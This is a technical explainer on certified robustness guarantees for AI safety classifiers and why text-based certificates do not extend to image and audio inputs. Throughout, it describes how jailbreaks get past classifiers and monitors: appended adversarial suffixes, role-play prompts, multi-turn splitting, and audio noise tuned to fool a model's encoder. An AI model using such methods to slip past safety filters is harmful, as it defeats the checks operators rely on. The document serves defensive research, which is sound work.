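# Extending robustness guarantees from text safety classifiers to image and audio inputs

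## Safety classifiers and what a certificate promises

A safety classifier is a model that labels the input to another AI model, called the protected model, as safe or unsafe, either before the protected model sees the input or while it works on an answer. A chatbot operator can use a classifier to catch and refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, which gives anyone who wants the instructions a reason to reword, pad or disguise the request until the label changes. For text, researchers have built classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the prompt within a stated limit can switch the label from unsafe to safe. Protected models now also accept images and audio, which a guarantee about the words of a prompt does not cover.

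Safety classifiers can handle a picture or a recording in two ways. In the first, a converter, such as an image captioner or a speech recognizer, turns the input into text, which a text classifier then classifies. In the second, a multimodal classifier takes the pixels or sound directly. LLaVA-Guard is a multimodal classifier. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave it a text prompt, an image and a written safety policy, and it returned a single classification for the combination. Classifying text and images together matters because a caption and a picture can each be harmless alone but hateful in combination.

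*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how a multimodal model processes its inputs. A separate encoder for each kind of input turns it into a list of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists, and a decoder produces the output. Developers often train the encoders beforehand on images alone or sound alone, and the multimodal model inherits their weaknesses. For example, noise that fools a standard image classifier can also fool the image encoder of a much larger model.

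### Failed attacks and impossible attacks

Neural networks can change their output when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. The natural way to test a defence against them is to attack it, but a defence that withstands existing attacks often fails against later ones. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from text. Attackers appended automatically generated gibberish to harmful prompts, defenders responded with filters that flag improbable wording, and attackers then generated natural-looking strings that got past the filters.

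*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of bounds on true robustness, the share of inputs whose classification no permitted change can flip. If an attack succeeds on 20 percent of the inputs, true robustness is at most 80 percent, and a better attack may reduce that figure. A certificate gives a lower bound. If 30 percent of the inputs are proven robust, true robustness is at least 30 percent.

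Their experiments show how misleading the upper figure can be. In tests on 50 harmful prompts and three language models, an attacker with full access to the model and defence reduced the refusal rate to between 0 and 2 percent for every defence that involved no randomness. When the defence randomly masked or replaced parts of the prompt, the same attack left refusal rates of 62 to 88 percent. Chen and colleagues still expect the real robustness to be quite low, because the attacker could append 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), enough to recast a harmful request as a harmless one. They think the random noise mostly hampered the search for a working attack.

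A certificate covers every change in its perturbation set, the exact collection of altered inputs that the proof is about, regardless of the attack method. This includes changes that nobody has thought of yet. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification therefore offers a way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are much more skeptical. They suspect that today's certificates provide "more security theater than actual security", because users take the word "guarantee" to mean more than has been proved. Much of that complaint concerns careless reading, which readers can avoid by checking exactly what a given certificate covers.

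### The parts of a certificate

Each certificate covers one input and has four parts: the function it applies to, the set of perturbations, the verdict guaranteed not to change under those perturbations, and the probability that the certificate is wrong.

It is easy to mistake which function a certificate covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established randomized smoothing in its present form. The proof applies to a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, defined by votes on noisy copies of the input. The original network, or base classifier, gets no guarantee, so an operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save computing time has proved nothing about the deployed system. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a longer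 chain, in which a model answers a question about many noisy copies of one image and a second language model judges each answer harmful or harmless. The certificate applies to the majority judgement. It therefore concerns what the protected model answers, whereas a certificate for a safety classifier concerns whether the input gets through.

Researchers usually describe the perturbation set by a distance and a budget, which is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. An image is stored as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, calculated by squaring the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The ℓ∞ distance (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest single difference. Both distances work equally well for the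 numbers that make up a sound wave.

A radius means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, the same budget changes each number by less than one level. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels lets every number change by 8, which amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

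Text has no comparable scale, because two tokens are either the same or different, so budgets for text are measured in tokens. Chen and colleagues count the positions at which two prompts differ (the ℓ0 distance), and Kumar and colleagues count the tokens an attacker adds.

Some changes that a person would call trivial are large by all these distances. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can alter nearly every pixel value, and Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual budgets are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends robustness within these budgets as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. That modest claim is probably right, since a classifier should at least withstand tiny pixel changes.

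For a safety classifier, certification should protect the "unsafe" label, because someone with a harmful request gains if it flips to "safe". Kumar and colleagues certify only in this direction, arguing that a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful and get it refused. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this one-sided problem, which also arises in spam filtering, malware detection and the removal of hate speech. It treats one class as sensitive. For an input x in that class, a certificate of radius r guarantees that x + δ keeps the label of x for every change δ of size less than r, while inputs in the other class get no such guarantee.

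Certifying only that unsafe inputs stay classified as unsafe assumes that the attacker wants to get harmful content past the classifier. But if a model reads web pages on a user's behalf, the author of a page might plant an image that triggers a false alarm and gets the page or the whole task blocked. An operator worried about this would need a second certificate guaranteeing that safe inputs stay classified as safe.

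A certificate also guarantees that a verdict is stable, whether or not it is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same average vote of 0.75. Every input would get a certificate, but the certificates would be useless. They add that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the input, since a successfully disguised input can also get a certificate for the wrong label.

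In a safety setting, the useful certificate is the one for the harmful image before the attacker altered it. If the smoothed classifier labels that original unsafe with a certified radius R, it also labels every altered version within R unsafe. But the operator sees only the version that arrives. To judge the protection in advance, the operator has to rely on certified accuracy for harmful inputs, which is the share of harmful test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given budget.

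The last part of a certificate is its probability of error. Some certificates hold with certainty, such as those that Pfrommer and colleagues compute from a formula without sampling. Randomized smoothing relies on random samples and has an error level α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001 in most of their experiments. At that level, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of reporting a radius within which the smoothed classifier's verdict changes. If the certificate is right, no attack within the radius changes that verdict, so α is not the probability of a successful attack. Among 10,000 inputs certified at this level, up to ten certificates would be wrong on average.

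### Gaussian randomized smoothing

Direct proofs about large networks are expensive. Methods that track bounds through a network layer by layer need time and memory that grow with the model, as Cullen and colleagues explain, and they restrict how engineers may build it. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the base classifier as a black box and running it many times. With two labels, safe and unsafe, the procedure for one image is short:

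1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the "unsafe" votes.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true vote share, the share that infinitely many copies would give.
4. If p exceeds one half, report the verdict "unsafe" with the certified radius below. Otherwise abstain.

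R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹ is 0 at 0.5, about 1.23 at 0.89, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The radius R is an ℓ2 distance.

The bound in the third step usually comes from the standard Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934. Suppose k of the n votes are "unsafe". The method finds the share p at which a count of k or more would occur with probability exactly α. A smaller true share would make such a count even less likely, so p is a safe lower estimate. With 9,000 "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.89 and the certified radius about 1.23σ. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 other copies to guess the most common label, and leave those copies out of the main count. This step is unnecessary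 for a safety classifier, because the label of interest is already known to be "unsafe".

Seferis and colleagues explain intuitively why votes on random noise are informative about deliberate attacks. A small change to the image can alter the base classifier's output arbitrarily, but the smoothed classifier depends on a whole cloud of points around the image, and a small shift cannot change that cloud much. The proof puts a number on this limit by assuming the worst about the base classifier.

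We know from the votes only that the base classifier labels at least a share p of the cloud around the image x unsafe. For a change δ to the image, the worst case is the classifier that fits this fact and has the fewest "unsafe" votes in the cloud around x + δ. Its "unsafe" region covers points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that the optimal region consists of the points with the lowest ratio of probability in the new cloud to probability in the old one, added from the lowest ratio upwards until the region holds a share p of the old cloud.

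For Gaussian noise the squared terms in that ratio cancel, as Chen and colleagues show in a compact derivation, and only a point's position along the direction of δ matters. So the worst classifier is a flat cut through space, perpendicular to δ, with everything on the near side labelled unsafe. The cut lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards the cut by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, shrinks that distance, and the remaining share of "unsafe" votes is

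Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from the base classifier's vote share alone, because the flat cut is a possible classifier with that vote share and it fails just beyond R. Real networks are rarely this worst case, so their true radius may be larger than the certified one.

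The number of copies limits the radius the procedure can certify. In the best case, all n votes are "unsafe", and the Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, p ≈ 0.99931 and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.2. No input can therefore have a certified radius above roughly 3.2σ, even if the base classifier labels every input unsafe. Ten times as many copies raise this limit only to about 3.8σ.

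More noise also increases the certified radius, but it makes images harder for the base classifier to recognize. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images, and they measured the tradeoff on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of the images correctly and certified 49 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it certified 12 percent at a radius of 3.0 but labelled only 44 percent correctly.

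Certifying one of these images with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the procedure abstained on 12 percent of the images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still force abstentions by pushing the vote share close to one half, so the operator of a safety classifier would have to treat an abstention as "unsafe" for the guarantee to hold.

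### Moving the decision threshold

Nothing obliges a safety classifier to decide by majority. The operator can choose a decision threshold τ and label an input unsafe whenever the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds it. The proof carries over with τ in place of one half, and the radius that Delattre and colleagues state for this case is

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

When τ = 0.5, the second term is zero and the expression reduces to the majority formula. For τ below 0.5, Φ⁻¹(τ) is negative, so lowering the threshold always increases the radius.

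Delattre and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in setting τ to 0.000046, for which Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.9. This raises the radius for the input with 9,000 "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 from 1.23σ to 5.1σ, and the ceiling for unanimous votes from 3.2σ to 7.1σ. Even an input with a lower bound of 0.2, which a majority vote could not certify as unsafe, gets a radius of about 3.1σ.

Delattre and colleagues call this choice conservative. For harmful inputs it is, since the smoothed classifier stops labeling an input "unsafe" only when almost no noisy copy supports that label. But at this threshold an image counts as unsafe if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 gets an "unsafe" vote, so a base classifier with even a very small error rate on noisy pictures will produce false alarms on harmless inputs. By the same Clopper–Pearson arithmetic, at an error level of 0.01, an operator needs about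 100,000 copies without a single "unsafe" vote to conclude that the true share of such votes is below the threshold.

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that labels everything unsafe. It has an infinite certified radius on the sensitive class and zero accuracy on the other. To make comparisons fair, they set each classifier's threshold so that it is equally accurate on both classes before any attack, then compare certified radii. A certified radius for "unsafe" is almost meaningless without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

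## How guarantees for text classifiers are built

Gaussian smoothing does not work on text because tokens are discrete and cannot have numerical noise added to them, so researchers have certified text classifiers in other ways. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the incoming prompt and classifies every shortened version, which protects against added text. Discrete randomized smoothing masks or replaces tokens at random and counts the classifier's votes across the altered copies, which also protects against changes to existing words.

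### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check for an attacker who leaves a harmful request intact and adds tokens to it. The simplest version covers tokens added at the end. The operator picks a maximum erase length d and an ordinary safety classifier as the base classifier, and then treats each incoming prompt as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run it again, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to the last d.
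3. Label the prompt unsafe if the base classifier flags any of these d + 1 versions, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the attacker appends six tokens of gibberish to a harmful request and the operator has set d to 10. One of the eleven versions omits exactly those six tokens, which leaves the original request. If the base classifier flags that request, erase-and-check also labels the prompt with the six tokens added as unsafe.

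For the proof, let P be a harmful prompt that the base classifier flags, and let α be any sequence of at most d tokens. The versions of P + α include the one with all of α removed, which is P. The base classifier flags P, and one flagged version is enough for P + α to be flagged, however the base classifier labels the others.

Attackers can also put their text in the middle of a request. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds one unbroken block of up to d tokens anywhere in the prompt, so the defender erases each possible block of up to d tokens in turn and classifies what remains. In an infusion attack, the attacker scatters up to d tokens through the prompt, so the defender does the same with every possible subset of up to d tokens. The proof still holds because one of the erasures removes exactly the attacker's tokens and leaves P. It also holds when an insertion splits a token of P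 in two, because the defender converts each shortened version back to text before classifying it.

What changes is the number of versions to classify. For an incoming prompt of n tokens, including the attacker's, the counts are:

| Form | Versions to classify | n = 30, d = 3 | n = 30, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 88 | 411 |
| Infusion | sum of C(n, i) for i from 0 to d | 4,526 | about 1.05 billion |

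C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. For infusion with three erasures, the total of 4,526 is made up of the full prompt, 30 versions with one token missing, 435 with two missing and 4,060 with three missing.

The insertion form extends to several separate blocks, but the number of versions then grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ for k blocks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that needed the infusion form, but included it to show that the method could handle such an attack.

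### What erase-and-check achieved

Kumar and colleagues presented the method at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, using two base classifiers that are now several generations old. They instructed Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on labelled prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 short requests for things like malware or fake news.

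Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of the 520 requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests in a test set held out from training. These figures are also the certified accuracies of erase-and-check, and measuring them required no attack. If the base classifier flags a harmful prompt in its original form, erase-and-check is proven to flag it after any permitted addition of up to d tokens. The share of original prompts that the base classifier flags is therefore a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check catches under any such attack. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, and for such a classifier the bound applies to the average detection rate.

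Certified accuracy therefore doesn't depend on d. It is 92 percent whether one token is added or a thousand. A larger d does increase computing time and false alarms, because each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each check erred independently on 1 percent of harmless texts, 21 checks would raise a false alarm on 19 percent of them.

The measured rates were much better than that. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, erase-and-check passed 97 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT. Shortened versions of one prompt resemble each other, so errors on them tend to coincide. Kumar and colleagues also prepared the base classifiers for fragments by telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete, and by training DistilBERT on erased versions of harmless prompts, labelled safe. They did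 not train it on erased versions of harmful prompts, since part of a harmful request may be harmless.

An automated attack that appended 12 tokens to prompts cut DistilBERT's detection rate from 100 percent to zero when the classifier ran without erase-and-check. Erase-and-check guarantees that if DistilBERT flags a prompt in its original form, appending a suffix of up to d tokens can't prevent detection.

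Long running times limit the more general forms. On one high-end graphics processor, the insertion form with DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to 30 erased tokens. The infusion form took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. A faster variant of the suffix form checks only a random 30 percent of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90 percent of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate because it may skip the version with exactly the attack tokens removed.

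The test prompts were also easy in that they were short, averaging about 16 tokens, and stated the harm outright. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score on 120 of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 97.5 percent on requests of the same kind, and it is weak evidence about other kinds.

### One vote or a majority

Kumar and colleagues compared their rule with a smoothing rule that uses the same shortened versions of a prompt, with erasure in place of noise. The smoothing rule labels the prompt unsafe only if the base classifier flags a majority of these versions. The defender classifies every version instead of a random sample, which favours smoothing by removing statistical error.

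Even so, the majority rule certifies much shorter suffixes than erase-and-check. Let s be the number of versions of the original harmful prompt that the base classifier flags. The majority rule can certify a suffix of at most s − 1 or d/2 tokens, whichever is smaller, rounded down. An appended suffix of length |α| adds |α| new versions that still contain some of the attacker's text, and in the worst case the base classifier labels all of them as safe. With d = 20, the majority rule can therefore certify at most 10 tokens, while erase-and-check certifies all 20. If the base classifier stops recognizing a short request once five of its tokens are missing, s is only 5 and the majority rule's limit falls to 4 tokens.

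The comparison is fair to majority voting but not to smoothing in general, since an operator can also lower a smoothed classifier's decision threshold. Erase-and-check in effect uses the lowest useful threshold, where a single harmful vote is enough to flag a prompt. This threshold is practical because the suffix form needs only a few dozen votes, and a good base classifier can get all of them right on most harmless prompts.

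### Masking and replacing tokens

Erase-and-check fails if the attacker changes a single word of the original request, because no erasure can then restore it. Covering changed words takes a different kind of noise. Chen and colleagues analyse two kinds, both of which treat each token independently:

- Masking replaces a token with a special mask symbol with probability β and otherwise keeps it.
- Uniform replacement swaps a token for a random other token from the vocabulary with probability β and otherwise keeps it.

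The base classifier labels many noisy copies of the input, as in the Gaussian method, and the certificate bounds how far the share of "unsafe" labels can fall when an attacker replaces d tokens. This bound has no simple formula in Φ, but the worst-case argument behind the Gaussian formula still applies. Chen and colleagues state that argument as a knapsack problem.

Finding the worst-case classifier is a knapsack problem in which each possible noisy copy is an item. An item's weight is the probability that noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that noise produces it from the altered prompt. The knapsack's capacity is p, the share of "unsafe" votes on the original prompt, and the worst-case classifier fills it with the items that have the least total value. As in the Gaussian proof, it adds items in order of increasing value-to-weight ratio, which gives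 the exact minimum if the last item can be split. This minimum is a lower bound on the altered prompt's share of "unsafe" votes, and the certificate holds if it is above the decision threshold τ.

Even a short prompt has too many noisy copies to list, but copies with the same ratio can be grouped together. Only the d changed positions affect the ratio, so the calculation needs only a few groups. As with the Gaussian radius, no method can prove a higher bound from the vote share alone, at least for classifiers that may return any score between 0 and 1. A version for yes-or-no classifiers can be slightly tighter, but Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments because the computation it needs can grow exponentially.

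### Why masking is weak

Masking produces two groups of noisy copies, those that show the changed token and those that hide it. Suppose the attacker changes one token, β is 0.25, and 99 percent of the noisy copies of the original prompt get an "unsafe" vote. The original token is visible in 75 percent of all the copies. The altered prompt could never produce these copies, so their value is zero, and the worst-case classifier places 0.75 of its 0.99 "unsafe" votes there. The remaining 0.24 must fall on copies that hide the token. Both prompts produce those copies equally often, so the altered prompt keeps an "unsafe" share of at least 0.24.

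For d changed tokens, the mask hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and the bound becomes

p − (1 − βᵈ).

In the example, it falls from 0.24 for one token to about 0.05 for two and 0.006 for three, and it gives no guarantee for four. Even a vote share of 1 guarantees the altered prompt a share of only βᵈ, which shrinks exponentially with d. A majority vote could not certify even one changed token at this noise level.

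Delattre and colleagues call masking degenerate against appended text for this reason and use uniform replacement instead. A random swap can produce any token, so any noisy copy of the original prompt could also have come from the altered one, and no copy has a value of exactly zero. If every possible noisy copy of the original gets an "unsafe" vote, so does every possible noisy copy of any altered prompt, however many tokens the attacker changed. This is not true of masking. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the same vote share and for any practical noise level, uniform replacement never certifies less than masking.

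In practice, the advantage nearly disappears. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one of the sizes Chen and colleagues use, and β = 0.25, the noise turns a given token into the attacker's particular choice about five times in a million. For one changed token, the two bounds differ by only about five millionths unless the vote share is within five millionths of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the two certificates become identical as the vocabulary grows.

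Their measurements support this. To imitate appended text, they added 20 repetitions of a padding string to each AdvBench prompt and applied noise to everything after the prompt's first ten tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the base classifier and β = 0.25, masking certified an average of 6.57 replaced tokens in the noisy region, and uniform replacement certified 6.41. Masking can certify more tokens because the theorem compares the two methods at equal vote shares, and a classifier may recognize a harmful request more easily with gaps in it than with random words.

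These radii depend almost entirely on the very low decision threshold, again 0.000046. With masking, even a perfectly consistent base classifier can't certify more than seven tokens at that threshold, because 0.25⁷ (about 0.00006) is above it and 0.25⁸ is below it. An average radius of 6.57 is therefore close to the maximum. In six configurations with noise on the whole prompt, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero for both kinds of noise.

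The low threshold also means the certificate takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues classified a million noisy copies of each prompt, whereas the suffix form of erase-and-check needs 21 versions to cover 20 tokens. With 10,000 copies, as Delattre and colleagues used, masking at the same noise level can certify at most five tokens instead of seven. Their classifier for meme text was certified against an average of 3.26 appended tokens.

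More noise raises the ceiling but also hides more of the request. At β = 1, nothing after the tenth token survives, so neither the attacker's text nor the rest of the original prompt can affect the verdict, and the reported radius becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues compare this extreme to erase-and-check and warn that it can mislead, because some suffixes, such as an instruction to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous, make a prompt harmless. Erase-and-check would also label such a prompt unsafe.

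### How large a text certificate should be

When the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the certified radii are much smaller. With GPT-4o as the base classifier and β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens with uniform replacement and 2.00 with masking. The three smaller models averaged between 1.00 and 1.92.

For a short request, a guarantee that covers changes to two tokens may be about as much as anyone should want. A request to build a bomb stops being harmful if "bomb" becomes "birdhouse". For each of their 50 prompts, Chen and colleagues estimated by hand the fewest tokens that would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. Subtracting one gives the largest radius within which every altered prompt is still harmful, and this radius averaged 2.12. A classifier with a larger certificate would be guaranteed to flag some harmless prompts.

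On longer prompts, the certified radius falls well short of the radius set by meaning. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average radius set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but uniform replacement at β = 0.25 certified only 6.62. They calculate that noise of this strength could not have certified more than 7.96, because it replaces important and unimportant words alike. They suggest noise that depends on the text, but consider tight certificates for it an open problem.

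### Other certificates from 2025 and 2026

*CluCERT* (2025) uses noise that depends partly on the text. It masks some words at random and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, so most noisy copies are still sensible sentences and are easier for the base classifier to classify. The resulting certificate covers changes to a few individual words, but not a request that someone has rewritten from scratch.

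*AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by deleting tokens at random, at an adaptable rate. Deletion suits defenses against attacks that change the length of a prompt. If the noise deletes an inserted token, the original prompt could also have produced the remaining copy. With replacement noise, a single insertion shifts every later token by one position, and a position-by-position comparison counts all of them as changed.

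A certificate aimed directly at jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, appears in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). It compares the noisy copies of the original and altered prompts through the probability ρ that they coincide. For r changed tokens in a prompt of N,

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

which is the chance that k randomly chosen positions avoid every changed one. The theorem certifies the leading label if its vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1 − 2ρ.

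As printed, that condition seems too weak. Suppose ρ is one half and the vote is 60 percent to 40. The required margin is then zero, so the theorem would certify the result. But half of the noisy copies include a changed token, and those copies may have supplied 50 of the leading label's 60 percentage points. If the attacker flips them all, that label keeps only 10 percent. The usual argument requires a margin above 2(1 − ρ), which is impossible when ρ is one half. This may just be a slip in the formula, but an attacker could break certificates issued under the printed condition.

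### When no harmful core exists

All of these certificates cover limited changes to a harmful prompt that the base classifier recognizes. Many real jailbreaks are instead fluent texts that wrap a request in role-play or a hypothetical scenario, so that the harmful intent runs through the whole prompt. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences against such attacks. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

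They used only the suffix form of erase-and-check and erased 10, 30 or 50 percent of each prompt. At all three depths, 13.16 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 13.33 percent without any defence. At 50 percent, the erased part averaged 198 tokens, nearly ten times the 20 tokens in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The proof assumes a plain harmful request P with a removable tail, but a role-play prompt lacks that structure, so no erasure yields P. The other forms would not help either, because they also require an intact P, and they would need far more checks at this length. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, so the infusion form would need more than ten million checks per prompt even with only three erasures.

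In the audit's results for individual models, the attack success rate under erase-and-check fell from 56 to 43 percent on Granite 4.1 and from 24 to 20 percent on Phi-4, but rose from 0 to 11 percent on DeepSeek-r1 and from 0 to 4 percent on Gemma 4. A classifier that can only block prompts cannot make an attack succeed, so the increases must come from chance variation between runs or from how the audit implemented the defence. The nearly identical averages are therefore weak evidence that the defence had no effect.

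The test records contain a second puzzle. Pratap and colleagues counted every erased version as unsafe in 283 of the 1,800 records (one for each combination of prompt, model and depth), yet 91 of those 283 (32 percent) were successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under the original rule, a single flagged version blocks the prompt, so all 91 should have been blocked. Either "unsafe" does not refer to the base classifier's verdict here, or the implementation departs from that rule. The safest conclusion from the audit is the qualitative one that erasing text from the end doesn't isolate an intent that is present throughout the prompt.

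SmoothLLM, a defense based on random noise, did no better in the audit. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the protected model's answers. With SmoothLLM, the average attack success rate was 15.17 percent, slightly above the undefended rate, and on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24 to 38 percent. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the noise preserved the meaning of the attacks but disturbed the wording that triggers the model's refusals. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the increase on Phi-4 is the largest of 30 results, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

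An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, each harmless. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations of this kind with a monitor that examined the whole conversation after every turn. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those. A certificate for a single prompt would not apply to these attacks, because no message contains a harmful request for the base classifier to flag.

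## Why a text guarantee does not reach images and sound, and when it could

A text certificate covers changes to a sequence of tokens. A harmful request can also arrive as a photograph of a handwritten note or as a voice message, and then the attacker changes pixels or sound samples instead of words. The text guarantee fails for these inputs in four ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### Where the guarantee breaks

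A text classifier takes a list of tokens, so it cannot classify an image. A guarantee about three changed tokens does not apply to a picture in which the attacker has brightened a thousand pixels. An operator can train a classifier that takes pixels directly, but that classifier is a new function and needs a new proof.

The proof behind erase-and-check doesn't apply to images either. It works because one of a limited number of deletions removes exactly what the attacker added. Noise spread over a whole image alters nearly every number in it, and deleting an altered pixel does not restore its old value. The defender would have to subtract the exact noise, and there are far too many candidates to try. If the attacker can shift values by up to 8 brightness levels, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image could have moved by any of 17 amounts, so the number of candidates has about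 185,000 digits.

Sound added to the end of a recording is an exception, because cutting off the right number of samples restores the original. The suffix form of erase-and-check would therefore work on a waveform as it does on text. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, covering up to one second of added sound would take 16,001 checks. But an attacker has no reason to add sound at the end if adding faint noise to the whole recording also works.

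A converter can turn the picture or recording into text that the certified classifier can take, but a tiny change to the input can completely change that text. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, cite attacks that made speech recognizers output any phrase the attacker chose, with 100 percent success, and similar attacks on image captioners. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, attacked DeepSpeech2, a speech recognizer from 2016, on 100 recordings and obtained their target sentences with noise 27 decibels below the speech. In ℓ2 distance, that noise is about 1/22 the size of the recording. They estimate that people can hardly hear noise more than 20 to 25 decibels below the speech.

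Newer systems have the same weakness. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent attacks that made commercial multimodal models of the GPT-4o generation describe an image as the attacker chose more than 90 percent of the time. A certificate that covers two or three changed tokens does not protect against an attacker who can replace the whole text.

### What the protected model receives

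Even a perfectly stable transcript may not describe what reaches the protected model. In the usual design that Jain and colleagues describe, the encoder passes its output to the rest of the model without first converting it to a caption or transcript. Attackers can hide instructions in a picture or recording, and the model follows them as though a user had typed them, so a filter that checks only the transcript can miss harmful audio.

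An attacker can take a harmless voice message, "play some jazz", and add noise tuned to the protected model's audio encoder, so that the encoder's output resembles that of a harmful request. The separate speech recognizer still transcribes "play some jazz". The safety classifier's certificates don't apply, because they cover altered versions of harmful inputs and this recording started as a harmless one. A recognizer whose transcript provably cannot change within the attacker's budget would not help, because it would guarantee that the filter receives "play some jazz" and lets the recording through.

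Little is known about how often this would work on sound. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 attack and vulnerability studies, of which 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio.

One remedy is to give the protected model only the transcript. The classifier and the model then work from the same text, so the operator only has to worry about the converter. But the model loses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as a speaker's tone, a background noise or the layout of a chart, and that is often why the user sent a recording or picture.

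### When a text certificate transfers

Suppose the operator accepts that cost, or wants a guarantee for the classifier's verdict regardless. Let T be the converter, x a harmful image or recording, and T(x) its text. The text classifier labels T(x) unsafe, and its certificate covers a set C of texts around T(x). The guarantee extends to an input budget b if

T(x′) is in C for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ b.

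The proof takes one line, because under this condition every permitted input produces a text on which the verdict is already certain. The hard part is showing that the condition holds, since it is a property of the converter that the text certificate does not cover. If the converter bound and the text certificate can each fail, the probability that the combined guarantee fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. For example, if they fail with probabilities 0.01 and 0.001, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most 0.011.

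Whether the condition can hold depends on which texts C contains. For example, the spoken request "Tell me how to build a bomb with things from the kitchen" has twelve tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose a little noise makes the recognizer write "chicken" instead of "kitchen". The transcript is still plainly harmful and differs from the original by one word, but erase-and-check gives no guarantee for it.

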